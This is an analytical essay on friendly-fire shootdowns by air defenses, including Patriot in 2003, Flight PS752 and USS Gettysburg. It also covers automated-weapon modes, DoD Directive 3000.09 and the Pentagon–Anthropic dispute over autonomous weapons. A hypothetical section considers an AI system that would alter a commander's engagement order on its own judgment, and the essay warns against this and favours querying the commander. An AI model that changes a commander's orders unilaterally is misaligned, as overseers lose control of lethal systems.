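From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, fired missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. Some were ballistic missiles, which climb high, so a ship can detect them much sooner than sea-skimming missiles, but they fly much faster. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy head of US Central Command, told CBS in February 2024 that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot one down, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. The Palestine Chronicle also quotes him as saying that the missile takes about 75 seconds from launch to impact, but that figure is less certain because it isn't in Rev's transcript, and CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* mentions only "seconds".

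A flight time of 75 seconds is plausible for a launch at fairly short range. Cooper gave the missile's speed as about 3,000 miles an hour, and at that speed it would cover roughly 100 km in 75 seconds. According to the same broadcast, some of these missiles have a range of about 300 miles, which would take around six minutes at that speed. Commander Justin Smith, who captained the destroyer USS Mason, said he could see them one to two minutes out. If Cooper's figures for flight time and decision time are both right, the captain has between 12 and 20 percent of the flight time to decide. Task & Purpose, a military news site, likewise reports that the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

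A crew may get some warning before the launch. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded a carrier group there, said his crews would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and come under attack 5 or 10 minutes later. They worked out that the Houthis were using the drones to aim. A crew that knows this pattern can use the minutes after it detects a drone to locate friendly aircraft and check that its equipment works.

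Another destroyer used its last-resort gun to shoot down a cruise missile about a mile away. A missile flying near the speed of sound would reach the ship from that distance in about five seconds.

### Manual, supervised and automatic modes

Air defense systems can usually run in several modes, which differ mainly in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Mode | The operator's part in each shot | If the operator hesitates |
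|---|---|---|
| Manual | Must approve it | The weapon does not fire |
| Supervised | Can stop it | The weapon fires |
| Automatic | None, once someone has switched the mode on | The weapon fires |

Software can do much of the work even in manual mode. *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At one step, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the operator approves. At the next, the operator has "a restricted time to veto" before the computer acts. The army ran its Patriot missile system in what Hawley and colleagues call a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode", which is supervised mode in the terms used here.

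Asking a colleague a question delays the shot in manual mode but not in supervised mode. Suppose the computer allows 8 seconds for a veto, and the operator needs 5 seconds to read the display and another 5 to get a colleague's answer. In manual mode, the operator holds fire until the colleague answers. In supervised mode, the weapon fires 2 seconds before the answer comes, unless the operator stops the shot first and asks afterward.

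### Friend-or-foe queries and orders to stop

A friendly aircraft normally answers a friend-or-foe query automatically in well under a second, so the query fits into any of the windows above. However, it can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. As the earlier calculation showed, silence is much weaker evidence when there is a hidden fault, which may be in the aircraft's equipment or the ship's own receiver. A missile never answers, so a crew that already believes it is looking at one will expect silence.

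Commanders can also order crews not to shoot. In US usage, "cease fire" means that a unit stops shooting at an object but keeps tracking it, and missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order under which the unit must also stop those missiles from hitting, if it technically can. A commander may also set a standing restriction such as "weapons hold", which allows crews to fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. The self-defense exception is necessary, but it has the same weakness as the pilot's right of self-defense at Tarnak Farm, because a crew that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile will think it is defending itself.

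### A wrong hold and a wrong shot

| What the object really is | If the crew fires | If the crew holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| A missile heading for the ship | The interceptor probably stops it | Guns and decoys have to stop it, or people die within seconds |
| A missile heading for empty sea | The navy loses an interceptor costing up to $4 million | Nobody is harmed |
| An enemy aircraft | The interceptor probably stops it | It may attack later, but the crew can often reconsider first |
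| A friendly jet or an airliner | Everyone on board may die | Nobody is harmed |

A crew can often hold fire on an aircraft and look again. The pilot may answer a radio call or turn away, and even a hostile aircraft must come within range to release a weapon. Holding fire on a missile is much riskier because the missile won't turn back and the crew probably won't get a second chance to decide.

Whether a crew should fire at a suspected missile depends heavily on what else they think it might be. As an invented example, suppose they are 80 percent sure that the object is a missile, their last-resort defenses would stop 60 percent of missiles, and a hit would kill 30 people. Holding fire would then lead to 0.8 × 0.4 × 30, or about 10 deaths on average. If the object might otherwise be a friendly jet with two people on board, firing would lead to 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 deaths on average. If it might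 otherwise be an airliner carrying 176 people, firing would lead to 0.2 × 176, or about 35. The crew should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second, even though they are 80 percent sure it is a missile in both.

Once a display shows an object as a missile, the crew may stop considering that people could be on board. A mistaken shot then appears to waste only an interceptor, while mistakenly holding fire could let a missile sink the ship. In each of the next three cases, someone had labeled a crewed aircraft as a missile.

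### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which fire missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado that its computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile.

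*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a later Army Research Laboratory report, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the invasion. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and the other two hit friendly aircraft, so friendly fire made up 18 percent. With so few engagements, the long-run rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The rate was worse for aircraft alone, since these units fired at only two and both were friendly.

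In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the shootdown of the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. A short delay would probably have saved two lives, but the crew thought a missile was heading for their radar and so had little reason to wait.

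The operators could override the computer. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defense base at Fort Bliss, wanted to know why they had shown what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues spent much of the summer and fall of 2004 reading the official inquiries, interviewing people at the base and watching crews train. They traced the errors to decisions made years earlier:

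1. The designers automated most of the engagement and left the operators to handle whatever the computer could not. They paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether a person could do them.
2. Tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully fix this, and the warnings did not find their way into training or procedures.
3. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its units came to value reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question.
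4. Crews practiced routine drills more than judgment, and the army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

By 2003 a Patriot operator could stop a shot but had almost no grounds for doing so. The main evidence about an object was its label on the display, and nobody had taught the operator when that label was likely to be wrong. The army's inquiry called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

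The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2004 that Patriot move toward "man-in-the-loop" control, in which operators understand and direct each engagement. It also recommended training operators on confusing scenarios with events they had not been briefed on. The training is probably more important, because an operator who had to approve every shot but still saw only "ballistic missile" on the display would probably have approved the shot at the F/A-18. More manual control also has a drawback, because Patriot units made their successful shots at ballistic missiles in the operator-monitored automatic mode, and Hawley and colleagues think faster threats make some automation unavoidable.

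Hawley's account explains the shootdowns well, but it is a reconstruction that relies partly on classified inquiries outsiders can't check. Vane had also told the team what he suspected before they started, though the Defense Science Board's similar recommendations make it less likely that they simply found what he expected. Hawley adds that developers kept looking for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence, while the computer and crew together still couldn't reliably tell one kind of object from another.

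### Flight PS752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq and put its air defenses on alert for a counterattack, but did not close its airspace to airliners. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran at 6:12 a.m. About three minutes later, a Revolutionary Guard crew shot it down with a Tor-M1, a vehicle-mounted short-range missile system, killing all 176 people on board.

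The final report by Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (2021) gives this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:13:56 | The crew detects the aircraft |
| 6:14:21 | The operator reports it over the communication network, but the message does not reach the coordination center |
| 6:14:41 | With no answer, the operator fires the first missile |
| 6:15:11 | The operator fires a second missile |

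The crew had not realigned the radar after moving the vehicle, so every direction on the display was wrong by 107 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from the airport to the southeast appeared to be coming from the southwest. Studying the display for longer would not have exposed the error, because every direction was off by the same amount. Someone with a different radar could have noticed it, because that radar would have shown no aircraft in the direction the operator reported.

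General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, gave an earlier account three days after the shootdown. He said the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and was required to get approval. The communication system failed, he said, because of either jamming or heavy traffic, and the operator had 10 seconds to decide.

His account fits the investigators' timeline if the 10 seconds were the last part of the 45 between detection and launch. The short time doesn't excuse the shot, however. According to the investigators, an operator who could not reach the coordination center and had no order to fire was not allowed to fire. The command had set this rule in advance, choosing the safer option for airliners, but the operator fired anyway. He had another 30 seconds before the second missile and again fired without approval.

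Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its account needs outside support. A Canadian government forensic team concluded in June 2021 that the operator had probably acted on his own and had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It found no evidence of premeditation, but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for leaving the airspace open and for poor planning. The team had no access to the crew or to the Tor unit's records, so the only evidence of the failed call comes from Iran.

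### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had just attacked the Houthis, who answered with drones and missiles sooner than the crews expected. As the jets came back to land on the carrier, the cruiser fired at two of them.

Its crew had several sources of information that could have prevented this, but most were faulty. Air Force Times, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's friend-or-foe equipment also kept failing. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. A helicopter was landing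 on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead also had radar problems.

The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. They marked the two jets as "unknown", then someone identified the first as a Houthi anti-ship missile. Between 2:25 and 2:26 a.m. local time on the 22nd, the cruiser fired two missiles. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18 after its two crew members had ejected.

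At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer saw blue tracks, which mark friendly aircraft, on what others had taken for a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but investigators found that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

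The lawyer's observation was a useful check because it came from a display that disagreed with the cruiser's label. It probably came too late to save the first jet. It might have stopped the second missile if someone had ordered a halt within seconds, but the published times are given only to the nearest minute, which is too imprecise to tell. A later halt could still have protected other aircraft. Task & Purpose reports that the cruiser was tracking a third friendly jet, although it did not fire at it.

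US Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet that was lost. The Navy has since acknowledged the second missile's "near miss" in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). According to the investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times, the missile passed one to two plane-lengths behind the second jet, shook it, and exploded in the water, whereas TWZ reports that it fell harmlessly into the sea. The pilot had switched on the afterburners to outrun the missile and had seen its motor burn out. It isn't publicly known which of these made it miss, and neither outlet attributes the miss to an order from the ship.

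Investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain, whose decision to fire they found "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They judged the decision wrong given the information he had, so they did not consider the faulty equipment a full excuse. They also faulted others for failing to notice warning signs or speak up, and for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy removed the captain in January 2025.

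Gaps in training and planning also contributed. TWZ reports that the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's attack. Its captain was surprised to learn that evening that jets from the attack had stayed airborne to defend the ships, and he called his superiors about it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and skill level.

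The Navy later found the same friend-or-foe problem on other ships. It says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that the cruiser and many other US warships use, and it has started 15 training initiatives. A crew that knew its equipment was unreliable could have given less weight to a missing reply, even though no crew could have diagnosed a fleet-wide software fault in the last minute before a shot.

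### Kuwait, 2026

Three US F-15E jets came down over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* reports that, according to US Central Command, Kuwaiti air defenses shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

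The pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). Many people had first assumed that a ground battery was responsible. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait shortly before, and one source described the Kuwaiti forces as on edge. Central Command would not comment on the pilot during the investigation.

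Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* on 24 September that the Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as lost to friendly fire. Neither government appears to have published its findings by early October, so it is too early to blame time pressure, a failed query or the pilot's training. If the newspaper's sources are right, investigators will want to know how long the pilot had between the three shots, because each pause was a chance to notice the mistake.

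### Whether more time would have helped

One way to separate a shortage of time from other causes is to imagine giving each crew another minute and changing nothing else.

| Decision | Would another minute have helped? | What else could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot firing at the Tornado | Probably, because the computer would have changed its label | A crew that knew the computer sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles |
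| Patriot firing at the F/A-18 | Unclear | The same knowledge, or a fix for the fault that tests had found |
| The first missile at PS752 | Only if the call had got through | A realigned radar, or obeying the rule to hold without an order |
| Gettysburg's first missile | Perhaps, if the strike group's display had reached the captain | Working equipment, or a crew that knew it was faulty |
| The failure to order a halt after 11:25 | No, since almost five minutes passed | An officer who was ready to order one on the first report |

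Lack of time clearly mattered for the Tornado and may have mattered for the first shot from the Gettysburg. The minutes after 11:25 are different, because the strike group already had the decisive information and someone with authority could have acted on it. A standing rule could have helped, such as one requiring an immediate hold after any report of friendly tracks, with the crew resuming fire only when an officer had a reason to. Such a hold might let a real missile through, so a group under heavy attack would probably limit it to the object in question and others close to it.

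Hidden equipment faults are harder to deal with during an engagement. Another minute with a misaligned radar or a dead friend-or-foe receiver gives the crew more of the same bad evidence, and may make them more confident. They have to test the equipment earlier, by checking the radar against an airliner whose position they know or by querying one of their own aircraft as it takes off. These tests take a minute or two during a quiet period. If a friendly aircraft fails to answer, the crew should assume that others may fail to answer too.

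A wrong label can also make time seem shorter than it is. Hajizadeh said the Iranian crew saw the aircraft when it was 19 km away. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second would cover that distance in 76 seconds, but PS752 was flying at only about 140 meters per second and would have needed about 136 seconds. A crew that believed it was a cruise missile would have thought they had only a little over half the time they actually had.

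The misaligned radar still measured speed correctly. The slow approach was therefore a reason to doubt the label, and software could have flagged the mismatch between speed and label within a second.

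## Whether graded responses survive at machine speed

If a person approves each shot, software can show that person when an object is flying too slowly to match its label. Some defenses fire without such approval, so someone has to decide beforehand what the software should do when it finds such a mismatch.

### Defenses that fire without approval for each shot

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, calls autonomy in lethal weapons "a half-century-old reality". Its examples include the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a warship's last defense, and the Aegis and Patriot systems. Each can select and engage a target under defined conditions without a human pulling the trigger for every shot.

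*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that people program autonomous weapons in advance with a target profile, a set of technical indicators that sensors can measure. For a ship's gun, the profile might be an object flying low and fast toward the ship. Once an operator switches the weapon on, it attacks whatever matches the profile unless someone overrides it, so a false identification can lead straight to an attack.

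The defense has at most the flight time of the incoming weapon in which to react. A missile at 850 meters per second covers the last mile to a ship in about 2 seconds. Vehicle protection systems, which use small radars and launchers on a tank to destroy an incoming rocket just before it hits, have even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 200 meters per second from 100 meters away arrives in half a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and the launcher still has to aim and fire.

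In a saturation attack, the enemy sends so many weapons at once that the defenders run out of time or ammunition. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 5 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve shots at only 12 of them.

More weapons may come to work this way. NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Phalanx seems to contradict this, unless the official was not counting it as AI. That would be defensible, because similar systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules.

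### What people can set beforehand

| Preset constraint | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Fire only within 20 km of the ship | An airliner enters the area |
| Period | Automatic mode for 10 minutes, then manual | The attack comes in the 11th minute |
| Target type | Missiles and drones only | The software labels a jet as a missile |
| Speed and heading | Only objects above 200 meters per second that are flying toward the ship | A friendly jet returns to its carrier at high speed |
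| Number of shots | At most two interceptors per object | The first one hits the wrong object |
| Civil air corridor | No automatic fire along a published route between set altitudes | An airliner leaves the route, or a missile uses it |

A command can combine these constraints so that the weapon fires only at an object that meets all of them. They take no time during the engagement because somebody decided on them beforehand, but that person did not know which objects would appear. The speed limit in the table would have spared Flight PS752, which was flying at about 140 meters per second, but it would also let a slow attack drone through.

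### The argument that nothing else remains

The claim that only preset constraints survive at machine speed rests on an argument like this:

1. At machine speed, the engagement ends before a person can understand it.
2. Every graded response needs either a person's answer or new information.
3. Neither can arrive before the engagement ends.
4. Therefore, only preset constraints are left.

People who make the argument tend to leave the third premise unstated, and it is the weakest of the three.

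The first premise is true of a grenade fired at a tank. It is less often true of a whole attack, which may also include slow objects. A person may also be unreachable when there is plenty of time. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jammed or broken communications the strongest case for autonomy. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target such as a radar, might have an hour of fuel left but no contact with an operator. It can still circle and check again. If the target is still uncertain, it can leave it alone, which usually does the attacker little harm.

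The second premise is nearly true. A weapon can fire one shot instead of the usual two without any new information or human input, but responses like this rarely protect people, as the next calculation shows.

The third premise is right about people and wrong about information. No officer can answer within half a second, but another sensor often can.

### Five responses that need no person

A machine can query another sensor. Suppose a radar track has an 80 percent chance of being a missile, or odds of 4 to 1. An infrared camera already pointed at it detects missile-like exhaust from 95 percent of missiles and 10 percent of aircraft. If the camera detects such exhaust, the odds rise to 4 × (95 ÷ 10), or 38 to 1, which is a 97 percent chance. If it doesn't, they fall to 4 × (5 ÷ 90), or about 0.22 to 1, which is an 18 percent chance. The query takes a fraction of a second, and it can reverse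 the decision because the camera and the radar make different mistakes.

Firing one interceptor instead of the usual two saves ammunition but does little to protect an airliner mistaken for a threat. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, the airliner's chance of being hit falls only from 96 to 80 percent. Firing one becomes useful if the system checks the object again before deciding on a second shot, since the object may have turned or answered a query by then.

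An unguided rocket follows a predictable curve, so a defense system can calculate where it will land and not intercept it if that is open ground, as Israel's Iron Dome does. Without air resistance, a rocket launched at speed *v* and an angle of 45 degrees lands at a distance of *v*² ÷ *g*, where *g* is 9.8 meters per second squared. At 300 meters per second, that is about 9.2 km. Because the formula squares the speed, a 1 percent error in measuring the speed changes the predicted distance by about 2 percent, or 180 meters. A command would want a margin of several hundred meters around any houses. The method fails for guided missiles, which can turn toward a building late in their flight.

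A system may also be able to destroy its own interceptor in flight, which it cannot do with shells from a gun. If an interceptor takes 10 seconds to reach its target and can be destroyed by radio command until the last second, a friendly aircraft that identifies itself in the sixth second can still be saved.

Finally, the system can switch to manual mode when a test finds a fault. The watch on the Gettysburg did not know that the friend-or-foe equipment wasn't working, and a system that tested its own receiver could have stopped treating the lack of a reply as evidence. But switching to manual during a saturation attack would leave the operator approving 12 shots out of 20. A better rule would require approval only for objects that could be aircraft and let the system keep firing at anything skimming the water at 850 meters per second.

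### Fixed boundaries and rules that respond to events

All five responses follow rules written before the engagement, so a defender of the argument can reply that they too are preset constraints and that the argument's conclusion stands.

The reply is correct, but its conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. Fixed boundaries and responsive rules are both set in advance. A fixed boundary stays the same whatever the sensors detect during the engagement, while a responsive rule lets a new measurement change what the weapon does next, so it can treat two objects differently because of something that happened after the engagement began. The responsive rule counts as a check because it can change, postpone or stop a strike.

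Blanchard and Bruun note that some people class landmines as autonomous weapons. A mine stays in one place and is triggered by a fixed weight. Once a child has stepped on it, no further measurement can change the outcome.

A speed limit is a fixed boundary if the software applies it once, when the object first appears, but a responsive rule if the software keeps measuring and breaks off the engagement when the object slows down. Labels can also be either fixed or updated. The Patriot computer would probably have reclassified the British Tornado as its flight path changed, so a rule that delayed firing until the last safe moment might have saved the jet.

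A few seconds is too short for any response that waits for a person, such as a query to the commander, a counterproposal or a referral to a lawyer. Delay, narrower execution and refusal are still possible if someone has already written rules for them.

Responsive rules cover only the events their designers anticipated. An enemy who learns the rules can exploit them, for instance by flying a drone just below a rule's speed threshold. Responsive rules are also harder to test. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and testers may miss one in which two sensible rules together produce a bad result.

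The rule's reliability also depends on how designers build it. Americans for Responsible Innovation says engineers can trace why an input led to an output in older defenses, whereas machine-learning systems degrade unpredictably in conditions unlike their training data. An if-then rule such as "wait if the object looks like an airliner" is easy to trace, but if a trained model decides what looks like an airliner, the rule is only as reliable as that model.

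### Pauses between engagements

An attack at machine speed can include pauses. Suppose 40 missiles arrive in four groups, with three minutes between groups, and each group keeps the defenses busy for 20 seconds. The whole attack lasts a little over 10 minutes, but the weapons are firing for only 80 seconds of it, which leaves people nine minutes to think.

At the start of each pause, the software could report anything unusual, such as having engaged an object flying at an airliner's speed. An operator could then switch to manual mode for slow objects, query a friendly aircraft to test the equipment, or ask another ship's crew what they saw. If the software had wrongly engaged an object in the first group, these steps could prevent the same mistake in the second.

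A command could also make automatic mode expire during a long pause unless somebody renews it. That would force a person to look at the settings, but an exhausted crew that forgot to renew it would face the next group in manual mode. It would be safer to sound an alarm before the mode expires and to let it expire only for objects that could be aircraft.

### An airliner's route in a saturation attack

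In a hypothetical attack, 40 missiles are approaching an air base whose defenses are in supervised mode, and the airspace is still open to civil flights. The radar also picks up an object 80 km away. It is flying level at 10,000 meters and 230 meters per second, along a published air route that passes over the base.

The base's defenders want to stop any attacker at least 15 km away, and their interceptors fly at 900 meters per second. An interceptor takes almost 17 seconds to cover 15 km, during which the object comes about 4 km closer. The system can therefore wait to launch until the object is 19 km away, which gives the operator nearly four and a half minutes. Some of the other missiles leave only seconds. The operator can't examine all 41 objects, but the software can pick out this one, and the operator then has time to call the aircraft by radio or phone the civil controllers.

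Waiting is riskier if the object is a missile in disguise. Suppose it dives 40 km from the base and accelerates to 900 meters per second. An interceptor flying at the same speed meets it halfway, so to stop the missile 15 km out, the system must launch when the missile is 30 km away, 11 seconds after the dive begins. An operator busy with something else would probably miss the change, but a system following a responsive rule could detect the dive and fire. If the object dives only 20 km away, an immediate launch stops it at 10 km, closer than the 15 km the base wanted.

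How much the defenders can learn from an object's route depends on how often enemy missiles follow air routes. Before the defenders consider the route, the odds that any one object is the airliner are 1 to 40. Suppose 95 percent of airliners match a published route in altitude, speed and heading, but only 0.5 percent of missiles do. A match then raises the odds to 190 to 40, a probability of 83 percent. If the enemy deliberately sends a tenth of its missiles along air routes, a match raises the odds to only 9.5 to 40, a probability of 19 percent.

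Even then, holding fire is better. In the earlier ship example, a hit kills 30 people, last-resort defenses stop 60 percent of missiles and an airliner carries 176 people. With those figures, holding fire leads to about 10 deaths on average (0.808 × 0.4 × 30), and firing leads to about 34 (0.192 × 176).

If the enemy sent all 40 missiles down the route, however, an object that matched would have only about a 2 percent chance of being the airliner. Firing at an object would lead to about 4 deaths on average and holding fire to about 12. The command would therefore expect fewer deaths if it fired at every object, but doing so would almost certainly bring down the airliner. Postponing the shot would still help, because the airliner would be the only object that never dived. But waiting for a dive could also fail if a missile flew low and steady. The command's best chance to protect the airliner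 was to close the route before the attack.

### A zone drawn across an air route

In the second case, no attack has begun. At 1 p.m. a commander orders an automatic engagement zone around the same base, to take effect at 2 p.m. The zone crosses the civil air route. An AI system has the job of entering the order into the defense network.

Obeying silently would be a poor response, because the system can see the overlap. Refusal would be premature, since the commander may have a good reason, or may know that the civil authorities are about to close the route. With an hour available, the system can find out. The times here are invented:

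| Step | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the zone with air routes and flight schedules | A few seconds | 1:00 |
| Warn the commander that nine flights are due and ask whether the route is closed | 10 minutes | 1:10 |
| If there is no answer, refer the question to the deputy and the officer who manages the airspace | 10 minutes | 1:20 |
| Have the civil authorities close the route or divert the flights | 25 minutes | 1:45 |

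The system could also respond by proposing a lower ceiling for the zone. If airliners use the route only between 8,000 and 12,000 meters, for example, the zone could stop at 8,000 meters. It would still protect the base against missiles that approach low, and most of the conflict would disappear.

A lack of time at 2:05 would not excuse a failure to ask at 1 p.m., when the query was still feasible.

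If nobody has answered by 2 p.m., the system should default to activating the zone everywhere except along the route at airliners' altitudes. There, it would track objects but need an operator's approval to fire, unless an object dived or accelerated like a missile. Activating the whole zone would expose the nine flights to automatic fire, and leaving it off would deprive the base of automatic defense. If the attack came early, at 1:30, the same default could apply at once.

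If an AI system invented this compromise by itself, it would be changing a commander's order. The command should therefore adopt the default as a standing rule, and the screen should display it when the commander enters the zone: "Without an answer, the route stays in manual mode." The commander could override it by giving a reason, such as confirmation that the route is closed.

During the engagement, the system needs a default action for each kind of object in case it gets no answer. It should fire at an object that behaves like a missile and leaves no time for a second check. It should keep tracking an object that flies like an airliner, and hold fire even if no answer has come by the last moment it could safely shoot.

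### Directive 3000.09

The US rules on such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

It also contains a graded response. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. A vehicle protection system with half a second to act doesn't have time to query the operator, but it can still end the engagement because that requires no answer.

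The directive requires approval from three senior officials for most autonomous weapons, before formal development and again before they enter service. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from this review if they are meant to engage objects, not people. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those for testing, training and ending an engagement, and commanders may not adapt them to other uses without approval.

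The exemption makes sense for a gun that fires only at fast objects close to a ship. It is harder to justify for a long-range system such as Patriot, which hit two friendly jets in 2003 while defending against missiles. As worded, the directive bases the exemption on the kind of target a system is intended to engage, so a system prone to mistaking crewed aircraft for missiles still qualifies.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, and dates the memorandum to 5 June. That put the deadline for the update at 3 September, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon met it.

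Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that weakening the directive's safeguards, particularly its geographic limits and the ability to terminate an engagement, would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, DefenseScoop (2026) reports. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version, was less alarmed and told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change. Both could be right, since the memorandum sets a general direction and leaves the safeguards to the directive's update. It calls for systems that are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and correct them. If a defense reacts in half a second, people could do this only during pauses.

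Congress may also intervene. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has backed detailed rules, while the House version of the defense bill leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate rules may not pass.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defenses would be exempt. Five seconds could be enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as a shot at a marked ambulance, but not to check whether a building is still a barracks. The group also warns that human supervision becomes rubber-stamping when decision windows are short. A minimum period would not give the operator better evidence, either. For strikes on ground targets, requiring the weapon to recheck the target with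 a different sensor might prevent more errors.

### A telephone call during a missile attack

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, raised the question of whether anyone can be consulted during a missile attack. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in autonomous weapons. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to let Claude help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could help stop them.

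People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The company called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defense. In *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a defense official paraphrased Amodei's reply as an offer to work things out by phone. The article also quotes a similar denial.

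No recording or transcript has been published, and the two reports differ on details. Albergotti describes an exchange about hypersonic missiles in early December 2025, while the Post describes a January 2026 meeting about an intercontinental ballistic missile. There may have been two conversations. Michael's own account partly supports the company. He told Pirate Wires that he had described a drone swarm attacking a base at night, with an AI-assisted laser as the only defense, and that Anthropic granted an exception for it.

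If the military had to refer a decision to a supplier in the middle of a missile attack, it couldn't count on an answer in time. The company says it never proposed this and that the contract would have settled the matter in advance. Michael objected that this meant imagining every possible wartime scenario and negotiating an exception for each, which is a weakness of preset rules in general. Permission for "all lawful uses", which the Pentagon wanted, would have ended the negotiations, but the military would still have had to write rules for what the system may engage and when it must stop. Amodei also objected that current AI is too unreliable to control weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and a contract can't make it reliable.

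SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael later linked the dispute to Golden Dome, a planned US missile defense program, and said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk. The June memorandum also tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. It bars companies from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could presumably still build in warnings and queries if the government knew about them and accepted them.

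### The Red Cross's limits and the Geneva conference

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the development and use of the rest. A Phalanx gun that fires at missiles under traceable rules would probably be restricted rather than banned. The ban on unpredictable weapons could affect responsive rules, because a weapon that waits, checks again and changes its mode is harder to predict than one with a fixed boundary. If its designers write down and test each condition, its behavior should remain predictable enough. Predictability would be difficult to show for a trained model that learned its own conditions for holding fire.

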